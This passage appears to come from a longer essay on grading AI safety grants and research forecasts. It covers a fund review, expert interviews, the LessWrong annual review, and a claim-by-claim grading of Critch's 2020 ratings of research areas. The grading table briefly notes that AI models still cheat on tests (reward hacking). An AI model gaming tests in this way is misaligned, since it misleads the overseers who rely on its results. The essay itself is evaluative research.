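Sempere had no rejected applications to compare with the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* later described projects that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalised them to protect applicants' identities. Outsiders therefore can't check how those projects turned out, but the fund could trace the real ones and publish the totals.

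Sempere kept most of the review private. He published two individual assessments and showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He feared that a negative public assessment would distress grantees and lead others to treat them poorly, even though most had probably taken risks worth taking. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee disproportionate harm.

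### Seventeen interviews and a yearly vote

An evaluator can ask experts what their field got wrong, rather than follow individual projects. McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts this question for *Big Picture AI Safety*, in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Others said that it had helped the leading AI companies start a race, or had neglected government policy.

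These numbers are minimums. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so if three people mentioned a mistake, anywhere from three to all 17 may have thought it was one. He chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. Many of them criticised MIRI, but no one from MIRI was available for an interview.

Some claims about the movement's mistakes contradict each other. Several people thought parts of the movement expressed views that were too extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid of dramatic language. Without a record of what each approach achieved, an evaluator can't tell whom to believe.

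One dispute that is easier to investigate is whether early research was too theoretical, as some of the experts claimed. Evan Hubinger replied that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. A reader answered that researchers could have started attacking Go-playing programs soon after a strong one became available in 2017, and could have studied the insides of narrower systems. An evaluator could compare the choice of theory with the real alternatives by listing the experiments that were possible each year and estimating what they would have cost.

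The interviews may be more useful to future evaluators. McLean also asked which research direction would reduce existential risk most, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. The most popular answers were governance research, tests of models' outward behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The answers show what people judged relevant at a known date and why, so someone could grade their component claims in 2030.

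Every year, the forum LessWrong asks its users to review posts that are one to two years old, so that the early excitement has faded and flaws have had time to appear. *Are we full of bullshit?*, an announcement of the review of 2024's posts, says the forum needs this because much of what its members discuss has no ground truth that they can easily check. It adds that even experiments on AI models may reveal little about the larger questions behind them.

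The review has three stages:

1. Users vote for posts they consider important. Stronger votes cost disproportionately more, with a vote of strength 1 costing one point, strength 4 costing ten and strength 9 costing 45. Each voter has 500 points.
2. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when users write reviews of them.
3. Users vote again on the posts that received at least one review.

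According to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts that year. Voters nominated 671, and 196 of these received a review and a positive vote total. The top 50, about 1% of all posts, were selected as the year's best. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

The review starts from a complete list, but it is better at finding ideas that people still like than at exposing ideas that failed. One critic pointed out that it includes no attempt to falsify anything, and suggested a separate search for popular posts that turned out to be false or badly confused. Another noticed a perverse incentive in the rules, since writing a critical review of a post that has no reviews helps it qualify for the final vote.

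A defender replied that anyone can find the fads by comparing a post's original popularity with its result in the review. The site also displays well-supported criticism next to the winning posts. But most voters belong to the community that made the posts popular, so the vote can't correct a mistake they all share.

### One rating from 2020

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rates ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how helpful further work in each would be for preventing AI from causing extinction or something comparably bad. The review of 2020's posts honoured it, but a supporter valued it mainly for showing how a senior researcher thinks, and wasn't sure that he agreed with it. The honour therefore gives a funder little evidence about whether the ratings were right.

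Interpretability and accountability scored highest, at 8. Preference learning, which teaches machines what people want in a form that can guide the machines' actions, scored 1. RLHF belongs to this area, and Critch listed the 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues among the area's instructive works. Since RLHF later became central to commercial chatbots, preference learning is a good test of the standards.

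Critch gave these reasons for the low rating:

- Companies would mainly use preference learning to design products and advertisements that appeal to consumers.
- Progress would bring powerful AI into use sooner, and leave less time to negotiate treaties about it.
- Advertisers already needed this research, so it was unlikely to be neglected.
- The hardest dangers would come from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, which can go badly even if each system serves its own user.

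He also scored each area's neglect, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what was necessary. He gave preference learning a 5 for 2015 and a 1 for 2020, and predicted a 0 for 2030. He worried that the area would grow rapidly in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on how AI systems fit into society.

In the comments, Christiano described a direct benefit he thought Critch had missed. If developers can better control what their systems try to do, a very capable system is less likely to pursue something nobody wants. Critch later replied that giving everyone a more faithful AI assistant does not automatically make society healthier and could hasten a disaster.

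Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumed that companies wait for a certain level of reliability, so better research mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. They were discussing robustness (how reliably AI copes with unfamiliar situations), which Critch had also rated 1, but the argument applies equally to preference learning.

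Suppose a system's reliability and speed each improve by five points a year, and new research adds ten points to reliability. If the company releases the system once reliability reaches 70, the research brings the release forward by two years and the product is no more reliable. If the company instead waits until reliability and speed add up to 150, it might have released the system with reliability at 70 and speed at 80. With the research, it releases the system one year earlier with both at 75, so the product is also more reliable. Release records could show which rule better describes what companies do, at least for ordinary failures.

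The table grades the rating claim by claim, using the evidence on RLHF and reward hacking from earlier sections.

| Component claim | What Critch wrote or implied in 2020 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | No forecast of how often AI would act against its users' wishes | Cannot be scored |
| Escalation | The hardest dangers come from many systems interacting | Cannot be scored |
| Usable result | Most of the necessary technical progress had already happened | Doubtful so far, since chatbots usually do what users mean but models still cheat on tests; rescore in 2030 |
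| Adoption | Companies would use the research in products and advertisements | Right about products; advertisements not scored |
| Counterfactual | Commercial demand would keep the area from neglect | Right that companies now invest in it; when they would have developed RLHF without safety researchers cannot be scored |
| Side effects | Powerful AI would arrive sooner, with less time for treaties | Direction plausible, with estimates from a few days to eight weeks; effect on treaties cannot be scored |

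The range for side effects is only a rough guide, because it combines Christiano's and Habryka's estimates, which measure different things.

The rating of 1 out of 10 can't be graded overall. Critch called his scores entirely subjective and didn't say how much a 1 or an 8 would reduce risk. The rating also depends on the threat model, since preference learning looks more valuable if the main danger is a single system that pursues its own aims. Seven of McLean's interviewees accepted some version of that threat model and two explicitly disagreed, so the choice between threat models is still open.

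An evaluator can say more about the quality of Critch's reasoning in 2020. His post is a better record than most because he published his reasons, considered harm as well as benefit, and tried not to defer to other researchers. Its main weakness is that it discussed only two ways alignment research might prevent a catastrophe and left out the direct one that Christiano described. Readers could see this gap at the time, so this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

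In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Perry asked Critch which safety problems industry would solve on its own. A rater could use that interview to check how broadly Critch applied his argument about commercial demand.

Evaluators cannot yet compare Critch's table with a simple alternative, such as spreading effort evenly over the ten areas. Someone who followed the table would have moved from preference learning to interpretability or accountability. To judge whether that was the better choice, evaluators would need to know how much each area reduced the risk.

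A funder could reasonably become slightly more confident in Critch's forecasts of what companies will do. But this forecast wasn't very difficult, because advertisers were already using preference learning when he made it. It also provides hardly any evidence about whether he has identified the most important danger, which matters more to a funder choosing between research areas.

### Would scoring do more harm than good?

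Grant-makers who know that someone will count their failures may choose safer projects. A funder can make this less likely by grading the original case for a grant separately from its result, and by judging results only over many grants. One reader of Sempere's review worried that the fairly good results it reported meant the fund was taking too little risk, though he wasn't sure he would stand by that.

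Scoring forecasts instead of successes doesn't entirely solve the problem. A grant-maker who correctly states a project's probability of success, *p*, has an expected Brier score of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.05 for a project with a 95% chance, 0.09 for one with a 10% chance and 0.25 for one with an even chance. Since lower scores are better, she could improve her record by avoiding projects whose results are hard to predict. A funder can remove most of this incentive by asking several colleagues to forecast the same projects and comparing her score with theirs.

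Harm to individuals is harder to avoid, because the field is small and grantees' names are often public. Even if a table is anonymous, readers may try to guess which three grants it counts as "not successful". Sempere dealt with this by publishing totals and asking one private individual for permission before using his case as an example. A 2019 grantee later offered to let him publish their evaluation too, but a set of evaluations from volunteers would probably leave out many of the failures.

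Keeping cases private makes the results harder for everyone else to judge. Another reader complained that a success rate means little when nobody can see what the evaluator counted as a failure. A funder could have an independent person regrade a random selection of the private cases and publish how often the two grades agreed. It could also make the published grades about its own decisions. "We had no good reason to expect this to work" criticizes the funder, even if the grantee did everything she promised.

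People may also start working to raise the score. If evaluators rely on quick internet searches, grantees have a reason to publish more, whether or not the work is useful, and funders have a reason to prefer projects with visible output. Evaluators respond to incentives too. After Sempere's review appeared, the head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received enough votes from forum readers, whatever its conclusions. He wanted to avoid rewarding evaluators for saying what the fund hoped to hear, but admitted that they could game this system as well.

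A funder can make the score harder to game by applying the full set of standards to a random tenth of its grants and drawing the sample only after the teams have finished. Grantees then can't know whose work will be examined closely. Ten cases out of 100 are too few to rank grant-makers, but they would show whether the funder's written reasons are clear enough for anyone to grade.
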